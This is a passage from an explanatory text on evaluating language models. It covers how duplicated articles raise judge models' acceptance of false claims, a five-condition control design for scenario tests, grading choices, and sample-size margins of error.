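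Copies are common in real search results. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, the researchers found that at least 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. They inserted claims into real articles and tested whether it helped to remove copies before giving the evidence to the judge model. When a language model had reworded the copies, removing them reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 67 to 14 percent and lowered its accuracy on true claims by only 2.4 points. Accuracy on true claims fell by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which relied more on repetition. The method didn't help when separate sources supported the same false claim, because there were no copies to remove.

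### Controls for a paired test

A test of whether a scenario confuses a model could run each claim under five conditions.

| Text in the prompt | Question | What the result helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is it true in the real world? | Whether the model knows the answer |
| None, in a second identical run | Is it true in the real world? | How often verdicts change on their own |
| An unrelated text as long as the scenario | Is it true in the real world? | The effect of adding any text |
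| The scenario | Is it true in the real world? | Scenario intrusion |
| The scenario | Is it true in the scenario? | Knowledge intrusion |

Adding unrelated text to a prompt can greatly change how many false claims a model accepts. When Metales and colleagues placed three copies of a report among seven reports about other subjects, the share of false claims that Llama 3.2 accepted fell from 71 to 40 percent, while the share for phi4 hardly changed. Without a control prompt that contains unrelated text, researchers could mistake the effect of a longer prompt for an effect of what the scenario says.

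The questions should specify whether they are about the real world or the scenario. A second version of the test should add the label "true only in the scenario", which would let a model express the distinction directly. The label would also hint at the distinction and could make the test easier, so the version without it should be kept. The scenario should appear sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, since a company's false instruction and a user's "suppose" may have different effects. Follow-up questions that challenge the answer, like those in the tests for implanted beliefs, could show whether the model keeps a correct verdict under challenge.

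A program should score the verdicts where possible. If the answers vary too much for that, people should grade a sample of answers to each instruction separately, because a judge's bias may affect only the scenario answers.

The test also has to be large enough. For a pair accuracy p measured on N claims, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

At a pair accuracy of 70 percent, the margin of error is 9 points either way with 100 claims and 3 points with about 900. The 84 claims in *Beyond Verdicts* and the 80 in the main experiment on copied reports are enough to detect large effects but not to rank models that differ by a few points.

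None of the evaluations described here appears to include all five conditions. Jeripity Venkata's experiment comes closest, with three of the five. If researchers published the individual verdicts from such experiments, others could calculate pair accuracy and flip rates without rerunning the models.
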